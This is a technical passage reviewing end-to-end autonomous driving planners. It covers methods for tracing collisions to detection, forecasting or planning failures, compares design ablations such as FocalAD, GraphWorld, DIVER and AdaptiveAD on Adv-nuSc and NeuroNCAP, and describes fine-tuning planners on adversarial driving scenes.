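Testers could check both at once by adding the same fog to scenes in which the ego vehicle has to brake or swerve, such as those in NeuroNCAP. If the fog raises the collision rate much more in these scenes than in calm traffic, the planner was relying on its cameras to avoid crashes and could no longer do so in the fog.

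## Finding out which part of the planner failed

A collision rate doesn't show whether the planner missed the other car, misjudged where it was going or drove into its path despite forecasting it correctly. All four planners that Xu and colleagues tested output bounding boxes and forecasts as well as a planned path, so a tester can compare each output with the labels and look for the first one that went wrong.

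### Setting aside collisions that the planner didn't cause

In replayed traffic, a following car can run into the ego vehicle because it can't react. *AETHER* (2026) ran four planners, including UniAD and VAD, through the same scenes with recorded traffic and with reactive traffic. Of the 200 vehicle collisions in recorded traffic that were not the planner's fault, 98% were rear-end. In only 6% of the 200 had the ego vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds, so abrupt braking doesn't explain most of them. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell by 0.28 per run, while those that were its fault hardly changed.

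Testers should first remove collisions in which another vehicle rear-ends the ego vehicle, unless the ego vehicle braked hard for no reason.

### Three checks

For each remaining collision, the tester identifies the object that the planned path hits first and asks three questions:

1. **Detection:** did the planner place a box close to the object, early enough to respond? If not, detection failed.
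2. **Forecasting:** did the planner's most likely forecast put the object roughly where it really went? The forecast is wrong enough to matter if the planned path avoids the forecast box but hits the real one.
3. **Planning:** does the planned path hit the forecast box too? If so, the planner chose a path that was unsafe by its own forecast.

For the first check, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* counts an object as detected if a box with a confidence score of at least 0.2 has its centre within 2 m of the object's true centre. It ignores differences between vehicle classes, which matters for GenAD, another end-to-end planner, because the released version labels trucks and buses as cars. Requiring the correct class would have raised the share of GenAD's collisions counted as involving undetected objects from at most 18.2% to 32.4%.

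"Early enough" depends on speed. If the ego vehicle is closing in on a slower car ahead at a relative speed $v$, it can avoid a collision by braking only if the gap at first detection is larger than

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction delay and $b$ the deceleration.

When a planner that chooses among several candidate paths fails, testers also need to check whether any candidate was safe. If one was, the scoring failed, and if none was, the fault lies in how the planner generates candidates. *FlowR2A* (2026) presents a planner that samples 60 candidates, and describes a scoring failure in which it ranked an unsafe path above safe ones. The same distinction applies to SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

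### One cut-in, three possible causes

All numbers in this example are invented. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s. A car in the left lane drives at 6 m/s, and its centre is 13 m ahead of the ego vehicle's centre. In the last half second, the car has moved from 3.5 m to 2.6 m left of the ego vehicle, and it will reach the middle of the ego vehicle's lane in another 1.5 seconds. Both cars are 4 m long and 2 m wide.

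The human driver was slowing down for a junction and stayed at least 5 m behind the other car. The planner's path continues at 10 m/s. After 2.5 seconds it puts the ego vehicle 25 m ahead, while the other car is 28 m ahead in the same lane, so their bounding boxes overlap.

The ego vehicle hits the car in front, so the planner is at fault. There was also enough time to brake. With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 5.3 m, and the gap is 9 m. The cause depends on the planner's other outputs:

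| Planner's output for the other car | Comparison with the planned path | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| No box within 2 m | Not needed | Detection |
| Forecast at 2.5 s: 28 m ahead, 2.6 m left | Path passes the forecast box with 0.6 m to spare | Forecasting |
| Forecast at 2.5 s: 28 m ahead, 0.5 m left | Path hits the forecast box | Planning |

A forecasting failure can still begin with a detection error. If the planner's latest box for the car is 0.9 m too far left, it is well within the 2 m limit, but it makes the car appear not to have moved sideways in the last half second. The planner may then expect the car to drive straight on. Testers should therefore also check whether the boxes give roughly the right sideways speed.

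### The planners had usually detected the threat

Seyam and colleagues applied the detection check to NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop test that puts one vehicle on a collision course. They counted the vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time (a recall of at least 0.5) at distances of 5 to 35 m. By this rule, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

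The table gives DiffusionDrive's results as shares of all runs in each scenario.

| Scenario | Detected, crashed | Detected, no crash | Missed, crashed | Missed, no crash | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.822 |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 0.861 |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.915 |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 0.866 |

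DiffusionDrive detected crossing vehicles best, yet it crashed into them in half of the runs. Its crashes with undetected vehicles were all frontal, and they made up only about 8% of its frontal crashes. In the stationary scenario, its detector missed the parked car in 10.2% of runs, but the planner never hit the car in those runs. Perhaps the detector found the car in a few frames and those were enough to avoid it, or the network's features contained information about the car that it didn't output as a bounding box.

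The result doesn't depend much on the 0.5 threshold. When Seyam and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, the detected share of collisions fell from 97.8% to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and from 97.0% to 92.5% for SparseDrive.

The rule is less strict about timing. If two cars approach each other at a combined 20 m/s, the distance between them shrinks from 35 to 5 m in 1.5 seconds. A planner that detected the other car only in the second half of that time would still pass. Late detection was probably not the main problem, though, because both planners had an average recall of 0.84 even beyond 15 m.

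Seyam and colleagues conclude that planning is the bottleneck, but their test only separates detection from everything after it, so their "planning failures" include collisions caused by a wrong forecast. If a planner detects a car in the next lane and collides with it when it cuts in, the test counts a planning failure whether the planner predicted that the car would stay in its lane or predicted the cut-in and drove on anyway.

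### Wrong forecasts and unsafe plans both occur

Xu and colleagues manually reviewed some of UniAD's and SparseDrive's failures on Adv-nuSc and found two common types, which they call misforecasting and misplanning.

In one case, a car was overtaking the ego vehicle on the right, but UniAD wrongly forecast that the car would turn right and didn't yield. Xu and colleagues suspect that UniAD learned this from its training data, in which cars in the right lane usually turn right. In another case, a car cut in from the left and UniAD drove on because it expected the car to stay in its lane. This second case corresponds to the second row of the cut-in table.

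In the misplanning cases, the forecasts were reasonably accurate but the planned path was still unsafe. For example, SparseDrive planned a left turn while forecasting that a car would overtake on the left. This is surprising because SparseDrive is supposed to reject candidate paths that collide with an agent's forecast path. Perhaps all six candidates would have collided.

The review shows that both types exist but not how common they are, because Xu and colleagues give only four examples of each type for each planner and no counts.

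*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* allows a rough estimate of how often each part of the planner fails in ordinary nuScenes traffic. It tests UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, and counts any approach within 1 m of another object as a collision. The planners had failed to detect the object in 10.6% to 20.7% of these cases. In 45% to 61%, the planned path conflicted with the planner's own most likely forecast for some road user. Undetected objects, together with debris and other classes that the detection benchmark leaves out, explain at most 29% of the cases. These two groups therefore cover at most 90% of the cases, so wrong forecasts or misplaced boxes must account for at least a tenth, and probably more.

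These figures describe the planned paths before UniAD's run-time correction and SparseDrive's rejection step, so the complete planners should have fewer such conflicts.

The paper also tested whether UniAD's forecasts were good enough to prevent crashes on NeuroNCAP. It added a rule that brakes the car to a standstill when the planned path comes too close to a forecast box. UniAD kept its run-time correction in both versions.

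| Closed-loop collision rate | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| UniAD with the braking rule | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 33.3% |

In most of the stationary and side crashes, UniAD apparently had the information it needed but planned badly. This is uncertain because NeuroNCAP doesn't penalise needless stops, so braking on false alarms could also have prevented crashes.

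The rule hardly helped against oncoming cars. A learned monitor that triggered the same braking lowered the frontal collision rate to 43.6%, so braking could have prevented many of those crashes. UniAD's forecasts probably showed the conflict too late or not at all, so forecasting is a more likely cause of failure in frontal scenarios than in the other two.

### Forecast error on Adv-nuSc

The FocalAD paper (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) measured forecast error on Adv-nuSc directly. It used minADE, the average distance over time between an agent's true path and the closest forecast path. SparseDrive's minADE rose from 0.62 m on nuScenes to 1.12 m on Adv-nuSc. DiffusionDrive's was 1.23 m on Adv-nuSc and FocalAD's was 1.07 m, so the three planners rank the same by forecast error as by collision rate.

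The increase in minADE probably reflects worse forecasts for ordinary vehicles as well as for the aggressive one. The metric averages over many agents, and only one of them is adversarial. Adv-nuSc has about 37 labelled objects per sample. Even if the average covered only ten of them, the error for the adversarial vehicle would have to grow by 5 m to raise the average by 0.5 m.

The generated images may be the reason. SparseDrive's end-to-end prediction accuracy, a score that also penalises missed and falsely detected objects, fell from 0.482 to 0.15 on Adv-nuSc. This suggests detection was much worse, so the reliable detection that Seyam and colleagues found on NeuroNCAP may not hold on Adv-nuSc. Sun, Zhang and colleagues didn't run the planners on nuScenes-val-R, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the images. Reporting the adversarial vehicle's forecast error separately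 would show how much of the decline comes from its driving.

Because minADE uses only the best of several forecasts, it can also hide an important mistake. A planner that forecasts a cut-in accurately but gives it a 5% probability and drives on can still have a low minADE.

### Replacing the forecast with the true path

The three checks show which output was wrong, but not whether a correct output would have prevented the collision. To find that out, a tester has to replace the wrong output with a correct one and run the planner again.

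In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) looked for the component that caused each crash in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo has separate components for perception, forecasting, planning and control, and a simulator can supply the correct output for all of them except planning. They first gave the planning component correct inputs and had a perfect controller carry out its plan. If the car still crashed, planning was at fault. Otherwise, they corrected one component at a time until the crash disappeared, then searched for the last moment at which a correct output would still have prevented the crash.

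The method correctly identified the faulty component for all eight real bugs and for every deliberately inserted fault. Seven of the real bugs were in planning, so the evidence that the method can distinguish perception errors from forecasting errors comes almost entirely from the inserted faults.

Wan and colleagues assume that each failure has a single cause. They argue that two independent faults are very unlikely to coincide, because self-driving cars cover thousands of miles between failures. That argument is weak for adversarial tests, where failures are common. One error can also cause another, as in their own example, the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, which erased her tracking history and led to a wrong forecast. Checking only whether the software had detected her would have put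 the blame on forecasting, although the error began in perception.

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for an end-to-end planner. One obstacle is that the planning head works from learned features, so there is no obvious place to insert a true path. Seyam and colleagues came closest with the distilled copy they built to search for attacks. It keeps the planner's own planning head but feeds it exact boxes and map data through a small trained adapter. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, the share of SparseDrive's paths that collided was 1.60% with camera input and 1.52% with exact input. For DiffusionDrive, it was 1.33% and 1.07%.

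Exact positions thus prevented few collisions, but this was an imperfect replacement test. Seyam and colleagues trained the adapter to imitate the features that the planner normally produces, so it may have learned some of the flaws in those features. The adapter also received only the other vehicles' past movements, so the test didn't measure the effect of wrong forecasts.

This is easier to measure in SparseDrive, because its rejection step compares the candidate paths with explicit forecasts. A tester could replace those forecasts with the labelled future paths in Adv-nuSc and run the selection again. If SparseDrive then picks a safe path, the forecast caused the collision. If all six candidates still collide, better forecasts at that step wouldn't have helped. The experiment needs no retraining or new images, and the labelled paths stay valid whatever SparseDrive chooses, because the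 other vehicles in Adv-nuSc never react.

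## Model designs that raise or lower collision rates

Most published comparisons of collision rates are between complete planners. Two planners can differ in image resolution, forecasting, candidate paths and training all at once, so a lower rate doesn't show which difference was responsible. An ablation is more informative because researchers train the same planner with and without one part and run both versions through the same test. That part is then the most likely cause of any change in the collision rate.

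An ablation on ordinary nuScenes traffic is weak evidence about how a planner responds to a car that cuts in. The best evidence is an ablation on Adv-nuSc or NeuroNCAP, but few of the designs below have one.

### FocalAD: concentrating on five neighbours

A planner that treats all the objects in a scene alike can easily give the one adversarial vehicle too little weight. FocalAD, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, uses SparseDrive's approach to detection and adds one part that picks out the neighbours that matter most to the ego vehicle and another that puts more emphasis on forecasting them.

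For each agent $i$, the network encodes position, size, heading and velocity as features $h_i$. It also encodes the agent's position, heading and velocity relative to the ego vehicle as $e_i$. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each agent, combines these into a summary $c$ of the traffic around the ego vehicle. A small network $f$ then produces a relevance score $s_i$ and improved features $g_i$:

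$$(g_i,\, s_i) = f(h_i,\, e_i,\, c).$$

FocalAD keeps the five agents with the highest scores. It adds their improved features to the features $q_i$ from which it forecasts their motion:

$$q_i' = q_i + \gamma\, a_i\, g_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is a softmax weight that grows with the relevance score, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The features of all other agents stay the same. The network also combines the five neighbours' features with the ego vehicle's and adds the result to the features it uses to plan the path.

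The second part changes only the training. If $L_i$ is the forecast error for agent $i$ and $L_{\text{all}}$ is the usual forecasting loss over all agents, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{all}} + \sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 5}} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the five scores are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.56, 0.21 and 0.08 for each of the other three. If the usual loss is an average over 40 agents, each agent's error has a weight of 0.025. The top neighbour's error now has a weight of about 0.59 (0.025 + 0.56), more than 20 times as much.

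The neighbours have no relevance labels, so the network has to learn the scores from its other training goals. It could learn the wrong scores, because it can reduce the extra loss by shifting weight to neighbours that are easy to forecast, such as parked cars, instead of forecasting the important ones better. The published formulas contain no safeguard against this.

Even so, the ablation on Adv-nuSc is encouraging. These are open-loop collision rates:

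| Version of FocalAD | nuScenes, average | Adv-nuSc, average | Adv-nuSc, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.16% | 1.17% | 2.67% |
| Neighbour module | 0.12% | 1.11% | 2.57% |
| Neighbour module and weighted loss | 0.09% | 0.97% | 2.29% |

Together, the two parts reduced the Adv-nuSc rate by 0.20 percentage points, or 17%, and the weighted loss accounted for 0.14 points. If the three-second rates are averages over waypoints, as SparseDrive's appear to be, the three versions had about 830, 800 and 710 overlaps. The neighbour module's reduction of about 30 overlaps could come from 15 paths.

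Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that keep three or seven neighbours. The collision rates for three, five and seven neighbours were 1.12%, 1.11% and 1.13% without the weighted loss, and 1.00%, 0.97% and 0.99% with it. The exact number of neighbours therefore made little difference. All three versions with the loss did better than all three without it, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the loss's effect. The evidence for the neighbour module is weaker because it depends on a single baseline run.

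A useful further test would weight the forecasting loss by distance instead of learned relevance. If that worked equally well, FocalAD wouldn't need the relevance scores. A stronger baseline would also help. The version with neither part collided on 0.16% of ordinary nuScenes paths, compared with 0.10% for the released SparseDrive in the same paper, so most of the improvement on ordinary traffic only closes the gap to SparseDrive.

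Better forecasts may explain FocalAD's lower collision rate. On Adv-nuSc, its miss rate (the share of agents for which no forecast came close to the true path) was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for SparseDrive. But this compares complete planners, and the miss rate covers all agents, not just the adversarial one.

FocalAD's advantage over SparseDrive looks small in closed-loop testing. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes in the CARLA simulator, FocalAD successfully completed 17.30% of the routes and SparseDrive 16.71%, a difference of about one route.

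### GraphWorld: a graph centred on the ego vehicle

GraphWorld, by Song, Jia and colleagues, also concentrates on nearby agents but selects them by distance. A radius of 10 m gave the lowest collision rates in their tests. The selected agents and the ego vehicle form a star-shaped graph, in which each neighbour connects only to the ego vehicle. With eight neighbours, the graph has 8 connections, compared with 36 if every pair were connected. An attention layer then passes information from the neighbours to each candidate plan.

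GraphWorld's other main part is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Many world models generate future images, which is slow. GraphWorld instead keeps a compact list of features, the world state $W$, which it computes from recent motion, the map and the star graph. During training, it builds a target state from its forecasts and plans, picks a random point between the current state and the target, and learns the direction that leads from one to the other:

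$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{now}} + t\,W_{\text{target}}, \qquad v = W_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{now}}.$$

During driving, the network moves the current state along its predicted $v$ in two steps. It adds the resulting state to the planning features and uses it to reduce the influence of forecasts that seem unreliable. In a second training stage, the network also learns to make its current state resemble the state it will infer one step later.

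Song, Jia and colleagues tested these parts on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For nuScenes, they used six-second paths, twice the usual length:

| Version | nuScenes collision rate at 6 s (open loop) | Bench2Drive routes completed (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive baseline | 2.33% | 16.7% |
| With the ego-centred graph | 2.19% | 23.9% |
| With the graph and the world-state planning | 1.95% | 25.5% |

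In closed loop, the graph accounted for about 16 of the 19 additional routes. On nuScenes, the world-state planning contributed more.

Connecting all agents in the graph to one another, instead of using the 10 m radius, raised the six-second collision rate from 1.95% to 2.23%. On NAVSIM, it lowered the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 99.0 to 96.1, roughly what the baseline achieved without any graph. Selecting the 32 nearest agents also gave a collision rate of 2.23%. These results fit with what Roelofs and colleagues found, that only about 13% of road users in a scene are relevant to the driver. They also support FocalAD's basic idea, though the selection rule differs.

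None of these ablations used Adv-nuSc. Song, Jia and colleagues report only the complete planner's collision rate there, 0.742%, so the low rate could come from the graph, the world state or something else in the training.

The 10 m radius may suit Adv-nuSc better than other tests. Challenger's search rewards the adversarial vehicle for staying close, so it will often be inside the radius. But an oncoming car that approaches the ego vehicle at a combined speed of 20 m/s enters the radius only half a second before their centres would meet. The graph can't respond to the car before then, though other parts of the network can. FocalAD's scores take relative velocity into account and could, in principle, flag such a car much sooner. Running both planners on NeuroNCAP's frontal scenarios would show whether this matters.

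### DIVER: rewarding different and safe paths

FocalAD and GraphWorld change what the planner knows about other vehicles. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, change how it learns to produce candidate paths. They argue that imitation makes these candidates too similar. Each training example has only one correct path $\tau^*$, the one the human drove, and training maximises its probability:

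$$\max_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau^*).$$

The best solution puts all the probability on $\tau^*$, so all six candidates are near the same path. If a cut-in blocks that path, the planner may have no alternative.

The argument holds strictly only for a network that can tell every training scene apart. In practice, drivers do different things in scenes that look alike to the network, so the candidates still vary somewhat. Song, Liu and colleagues measure this diversity as the average distance between the candidates, divided by their average distance from the car's current position. On nuScenes, the score was 0.13 for SparseDrive, 0.15 for DiffusionDrive and 0.21 for DIVER.

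DIVER generates its candidates with a diffusion model that starts from six anchors. In training, it matches each candidate to a different reference path, so they can't all imitate the same one. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out paths and learns from a numerical reward. The main version uses

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{div}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safe}}.$$

The diversity reward $r_{\text{div}}$ is the average distance between pairs of candidate paths. The safety reward $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the negative of the fraction of waypoints that come too close to an obstacle, so if two of six waypoints are too close, $r_{\text{safe}}$ is −1/3. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, makes paths more likely when their reward is above their group's average.

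Unlike imitation, the safety reward can teach the network that a path is dangerous even if no human ever drove it. But it can conflict with the diversity reward, which has no upper limit, while safety can contribute at most 0.3 to the total. If distances are in metres, spreading the candidates by another 0.2 m adds as much reward as removing two dangerous waypoints. The planner then depends heavily on choosing the right candidate, which Song, Liu and colleagues acknowledge is still a problem.

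DIVER's ablations, like GraphWorld's, all used ordinary benchmarks. On Bench2Drive, SparseDrive completed 16.7% of routes and DIVER completed 21.6%, about 11 more routes. Versions with only some of DIVER's parts scored in between. Performance also rose, then levelled off, as Song, Liu and colleagues increased the weight of either reward. On nuScenes, the three-second collision rate fell only from 0.18% to 0.15%.

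On Adv-nuSc, the paper reports results only for the complete planner, which has an average collision rate of 0.752%. The text compares this with 2.06% for SparseDrive, but SparseDrive's three rates in the paper's table average 1.03%. The reduction is therefore about 27%, not the 63% that the text implies.

Diversity also may not be the reason for DIVER's low collision rate on Adv-nuSc. DiffusionDrive's candidates are slightly more diverse than SparseDrive's on nuScenes, but DiffusionDrive collides more often on Adv-nuSc. DIVER's safety reward could explain its low rate equally well. An ablation on Adv-nuSc with each reward switched off would settle the question.

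FocalAD, GraphWorld and DIVER share an author, Ziying Song, and all build on SparseDrive, so their successes are not independent. Replication by another group would add more evidence than a fourth variant.

### When a new planning module or more anchors make things worse

The nuScenes versions of DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive differ mainly in the planning module, so comparing them is close to an ablation of that module. The two collide about equally often on ordinary nuScenes scenes, but DiffusionDrive collides more often on Adv-nuSc (1.67% vs. 1.03%) and in Seyam and colleagues' NeuroNCAP runs (37.5% vs. 28.0%).

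DiffusionDrive's new module probably makes the planner more vulnerable to aggressive vehicles, since two quite different tests gave the same result. However, DiffusionDrive collided less than SparseDrive in simulated snow, rain and fog. Nobody has isolated the cause. DiffusionDrive also forecast other agents' movements less accurately on Adv-nuSc, so the two trained networks differ in more than how they plan.

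Theocharous and colleagues tested a much smaller change. SparseDrive starts from 18 trajectory anchors, six for each driving command, and they added three more per command, for a total of 27. To make the new anchors, they took evasive paths from their CriticalScenes data and grouped similar ones. The planner could then start from paths that swerve around an obstacle, but they hadn't yet trained it to use them.

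| NeuroNCAP collision rate (closed loop) | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 18 anchors | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| 27 anchors, no further training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |

With the new anchors, the planner crashed more often against all three types of threat. With 2,000 runs per version, an average difference of more than about 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent. Many runs share a scenario, so they aren't fully independent, but there is no sign that the new anchors helped.

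A likely reason is that the network had never learned when to choose an evasive path, so its scores for the new candidates are little better than guesses. A single badly timed swerve can cause a crash that the original planner would have avoided.

Training the expanded planner lowered its collision rate to 28.2%, well below the original. But Theocharous and colleagues didn't train a version with the original 18 anchors on the same scenes, so it is unclear how much the new anchors contributed, if at all. They hypothesize that dedicated evasive anchors explain why SparseDrive benefited more from training than UniAD, which has none.

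Checking the path after the network produces it has had a larger effect, without any new training. Ljungbergh and colleagues built a run-time collision correction for VAD that lowered its NeuroNCAP collision rate by 42 points.

### Planners that rely on the car's own motion

A planner can receive ego status, which is the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate, as extra input. Human drivers use this information too, and a planner needs the vehicle's speed to estimate its braking distance. But a network trained on calm traffic may learn to continue its current motion and largely ignore other vehicles.

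Li, Yu and colleagues varied where UniAD and VAD receive ego status. These are average open-loop collision rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes:

| Where the planner receives ego status | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.77% | 1.09% |
| In the BEV features | 0.62% | 0.54% |
| In the BEV features and the planning head | 0.37% | 0.33% |

Giving VAD ego status lowers its collision rate on nuScenes by 70%, one of the largest design effects on that dataset. The drop isn't evidence that VAD handles other vehicles better, because a network that received ego status and no images had a collision rate of 0.37%.

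VAD's collision rate rose when it received false speeds with unchanged images. The rate was 0.33% with the true speed, 1.71% with half the true speed, and 3.08% with one and a half times the true speed. Blank images raised it only to 0.54%. With a reported speed of zero, the planner stayed almost still and the rate reached 7.98%. In some of those collisions, recorded cars probably drove into the vehicle after it had stopped for no reason.

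Li, Yu and colleagues also examined which parts of the scene a simple planner of their own responded to. Without ego status, these were mainly the road ahead, but adding ego status shifted the response mainly to the area right around the car, often behind it. They conclude that the planner with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues proposed a planner called AdaptiveAD to reduce this reliance on ego status. One of its two branches plans from BEV features that contain no ego status, and the other plans from features that do. A fusion module, which starts from a summary of the scene, then weighs the two and produces the final path. This is meant to let the module follow the car's existing motion on an empty road and give the surroundings more weight when the scene is complicated.

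They repeated the false-speed test on nuScenes with AdaptiveAD and their own version of VAD:

| Reported speed | VAD collision rate (open loop) | AdaptiveAD collision rate (open loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.63% | 0.25% |
| One and a half times | 1.05% | 0.76% |
| Zero | 2.18% | 1.13% |

AdaptiveAD has the lower collision rate in every row, but it relies on speed only modestly less than VAD does. With a reported speed of zero, its collision rate was more than nine times its normal rate, compared with about eight times for VAD. Average L2 error is a better measure here because collisions are rare. It rose by 3.6 m for AdaptiveAD, nearly three quarters of the 4.9 m increase for VAD. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the same false speed cut AdaptiveAD's share of completed routes from 19.2% to 5.8% and VAD's from 16.9% to 3.5%.

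In the ablation, adding the second branch lowered the average collision rate on nuScenes from 0.22% to 0.15%. An extra training task that sharpens the scene branch's features lowered it further, to 0.08%. Two later additions reduced the L2 error but raised the collision rate to 0.12%. With 6,019 samples, each of these changes in collision rate amounts to only two to four colliding paths. Tang and colleagues also didn't repeat the false-speed test for the individual parts, so something other than separating the branches may have reduced the reliance on speed.

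The AdaptiveAD tests didn't include Adv-nuSc or NeuroNCAP. If AdaptiveAD gives more weight to surrounding traffic, the improvement should appear mainly on NeuroNCAP, where a car that continues as before will crash.

### ImagiDrive: planning with imagined images

ImagiDrive, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, combines a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, with a world model that generates video. The vision-language model plans a path from a front camera image, the car's speed and a text prompt. The world model then generates the images the camera would record along that path. The vision-language model plans again using the current image and the generated images for 0.5 and 1 second ahead.

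This loop runs up to five times, but stops early if a new path differs from an earlier one by less than about 5%. The software then selects the path whose direction is closest to the average of all the stored paths.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two vision-language models on NeuroNCAP, each with and without the loop:

| Vision-language model | Collision rate without the loop (closed loop) | Collision rate with the loop (closed loop) |
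|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 59.5% |
| InternVL2.5, 4 billion parameters | 48.6% | 44.9% |

The loop lowered the collision rate with both models, and with InternVL2.5 it did so for all three types of threat. The choice of model had a larger effect. Without the loop, replacing LLaVA-1.6 with the smaller InternVL2.5 reduced the rate by 18 points, while adding the loop reduced it by 7 and 4 points for the two models.

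It isn't clear that the imagined images lower the collision rate, because the loop also gives the planner several attempts and a rule for choosing between them. An ablation on 680 nuScenes samples from turning scenes suggests that the rule is responsible. The planner's average open-loop collision rate was 0.39% without the loop, and it stayed the same when the loop was added without early stopping and path selection. With those two included, it was 0.21%. This is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.18 percentage points amounts to about one sample. A better control would run on NeuroNCAP and have the planner make several attempts from the current image alone, then choose between them with the same rule.

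Imagined images may also be least reliable for dangerous paths, where they matter most. Such a path should lead to an imagined crash, and video generators render crashes badly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also list NeuroNCAP results for two other planners. Impromptu VLA, another planner built on a vision-language model, crashed in 65.5% of runs, and BridgeAD crashed in 72.6%. Impromptu VLA crashed less often than ImagiDrive against oncoming vehicles (59% compared with 74%) but much more often against the other two threats. It was also trained on far more data, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the design. Comparisons with SparseDrive are even less reliable, because its reported NeuroNCAP rates conflict and ImagiDrive's best result of 44.9% falls between the highest and lowest of them.

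### The design choices side by side

The first six rows cover tests that kept most of the planner the same and included a threatening vehicle. The next three cover ablations on ordinary traffic, and the last two compare complete planners.

| Design choice | Type of evidence | Change in collision rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting the forecasting loss towards relevant neighbours (FocalAD) | Ablation | 1.11% to 0.97% | Adv-nuSc, open loop |
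| Neighbour module (FocalAD) | Ablation, one baseline run | 1.17% to 1.11% | Adv-nuSc, open loop |
| Run-time collision correction (VAD) | Ablation | 92.5% to 50.7% | NeuroNCAP, closed loop |
| Nine evasive anchors without training (SparseDrive) | Ablation | 52.7% to 57.0% | NeuroNCAP, closed loop |
| Imagined images and path selection (ImagiDrive) | Ablation of both together | 66.8% to 59.5% and 48.6% to 44.9% | NeuroNCAP, closed loop |
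| DiffusionDrive's planning module in place of SparseDrive's | Close to an ablation | 1.03% to 1.67%; 28.0% to 37.5% | Adv-nuSc, open loop; NeuroNCAP, closed loop |
| Star-shaped graph in place of a fully connected one (GraphWorld) | Ablation | 2.23% to 1.95% at 6 s | nuScenes, open loop |
| Ego status as an input (VAD) | Ablation | 1.09% to 0.33% | nuScenes, open loop |
| Separate branches with and without ego status (AdaptiveAD) | Ablation | 0.22% to 0.15% | nuScenes, open loop |
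| Complete GraphWorld compared with SparseDrive | Whole planners | 1.03% to 0.74% | Adv-nuSc, open loop |
| Complete DIVER compared with SparseDrive | Whole planners | 1.03% to 0.75% | Adv-nuSc, open loop |

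## Training planners on adversarial scenes

Most of the design changes above require retraining a planner. Fine-tuning takes less compute because it trains an existing planner only briefly, on a small set of new scenes. It has produced some of the largest drops in closed-loop collision rates, though few groups have tried it on planners that use camera images.

The usual recipe has six steps:

1. Generate adversarial scenes from training recordings, so that the test recordings stay unseen.
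2. Give each scene a label, which is the ego path that the planner should have chosen.
3. Mix in ordinary scenes so that the planner doesn't forget normal driving.
4. Freeze perception, which means leaving the weights of that part of the network unchanged.
5. Adjust the weights of the planning head until its paths come closer to the labels.
6. Test the planner again on both adversarial and ordinary scenes.

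Freezing the perception layers makes sense if the planner already detects the threatening vehicle, as SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive did in about 96% of their NeuroNCAP crashes. It also keeps those layers from adapting to flaws in generated images. But fine-tuning then can't correct a planner that fails to detect the vehicle.

Three groups have used this approach, but the details differ greatly. Seyam and colleagues made scenes aimed at one planner, Theocharous and colleagues used CriticalScenes, and Xie and colleagues used RiskStage.

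| | Planner-targeted scenes | CriticalScenes | RiskStage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training scenes | 50 per planner | 100 | 549 |
| Share of training samples | 13.6% | About 48% | Five mixtures, from 0% to 100% |
| Label | Escape path with the largest clearance | Swerve or stop | Recorded, car-following or evasive path |
| Perception | Frozen | Frozen | Partly frozen in UniAD and VAD, trained in DiffusionDrive |
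| Training runs per version | 3 | Not reported | 1 |

### Attacking a copy of the planning head

To aim an attack at a planner, the software needs to know how a small change in the attacker's driving would change the planned path. For a camera-based planner, that calculation would have to run through the image generator, which is far too slow. Seyam and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the images. They copied the planner's own planning head $f$, froze it, and put a small trained network, the adapter $A_\theta$, in front of it:

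$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f(A_\theta(b)).$$

Here $b$ is the true scene data: the other vehicles' boxes and past motion, the lanes, the ego vehicle's motion and the driving command. The adapter turns $b$ into the kind of features that the planning head normally receives from the cameras. It has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86 million for SparseDrive and 92 million for DiffusionDrive.

To train the adapter, they ran the real planner on nuScenes and recorded its features $c$ and its planned path $\tau$ for each sample. The adapter learns to reproduce both by minimising

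$$\lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat{\pi}(b) - \tau \rVert^2.$$

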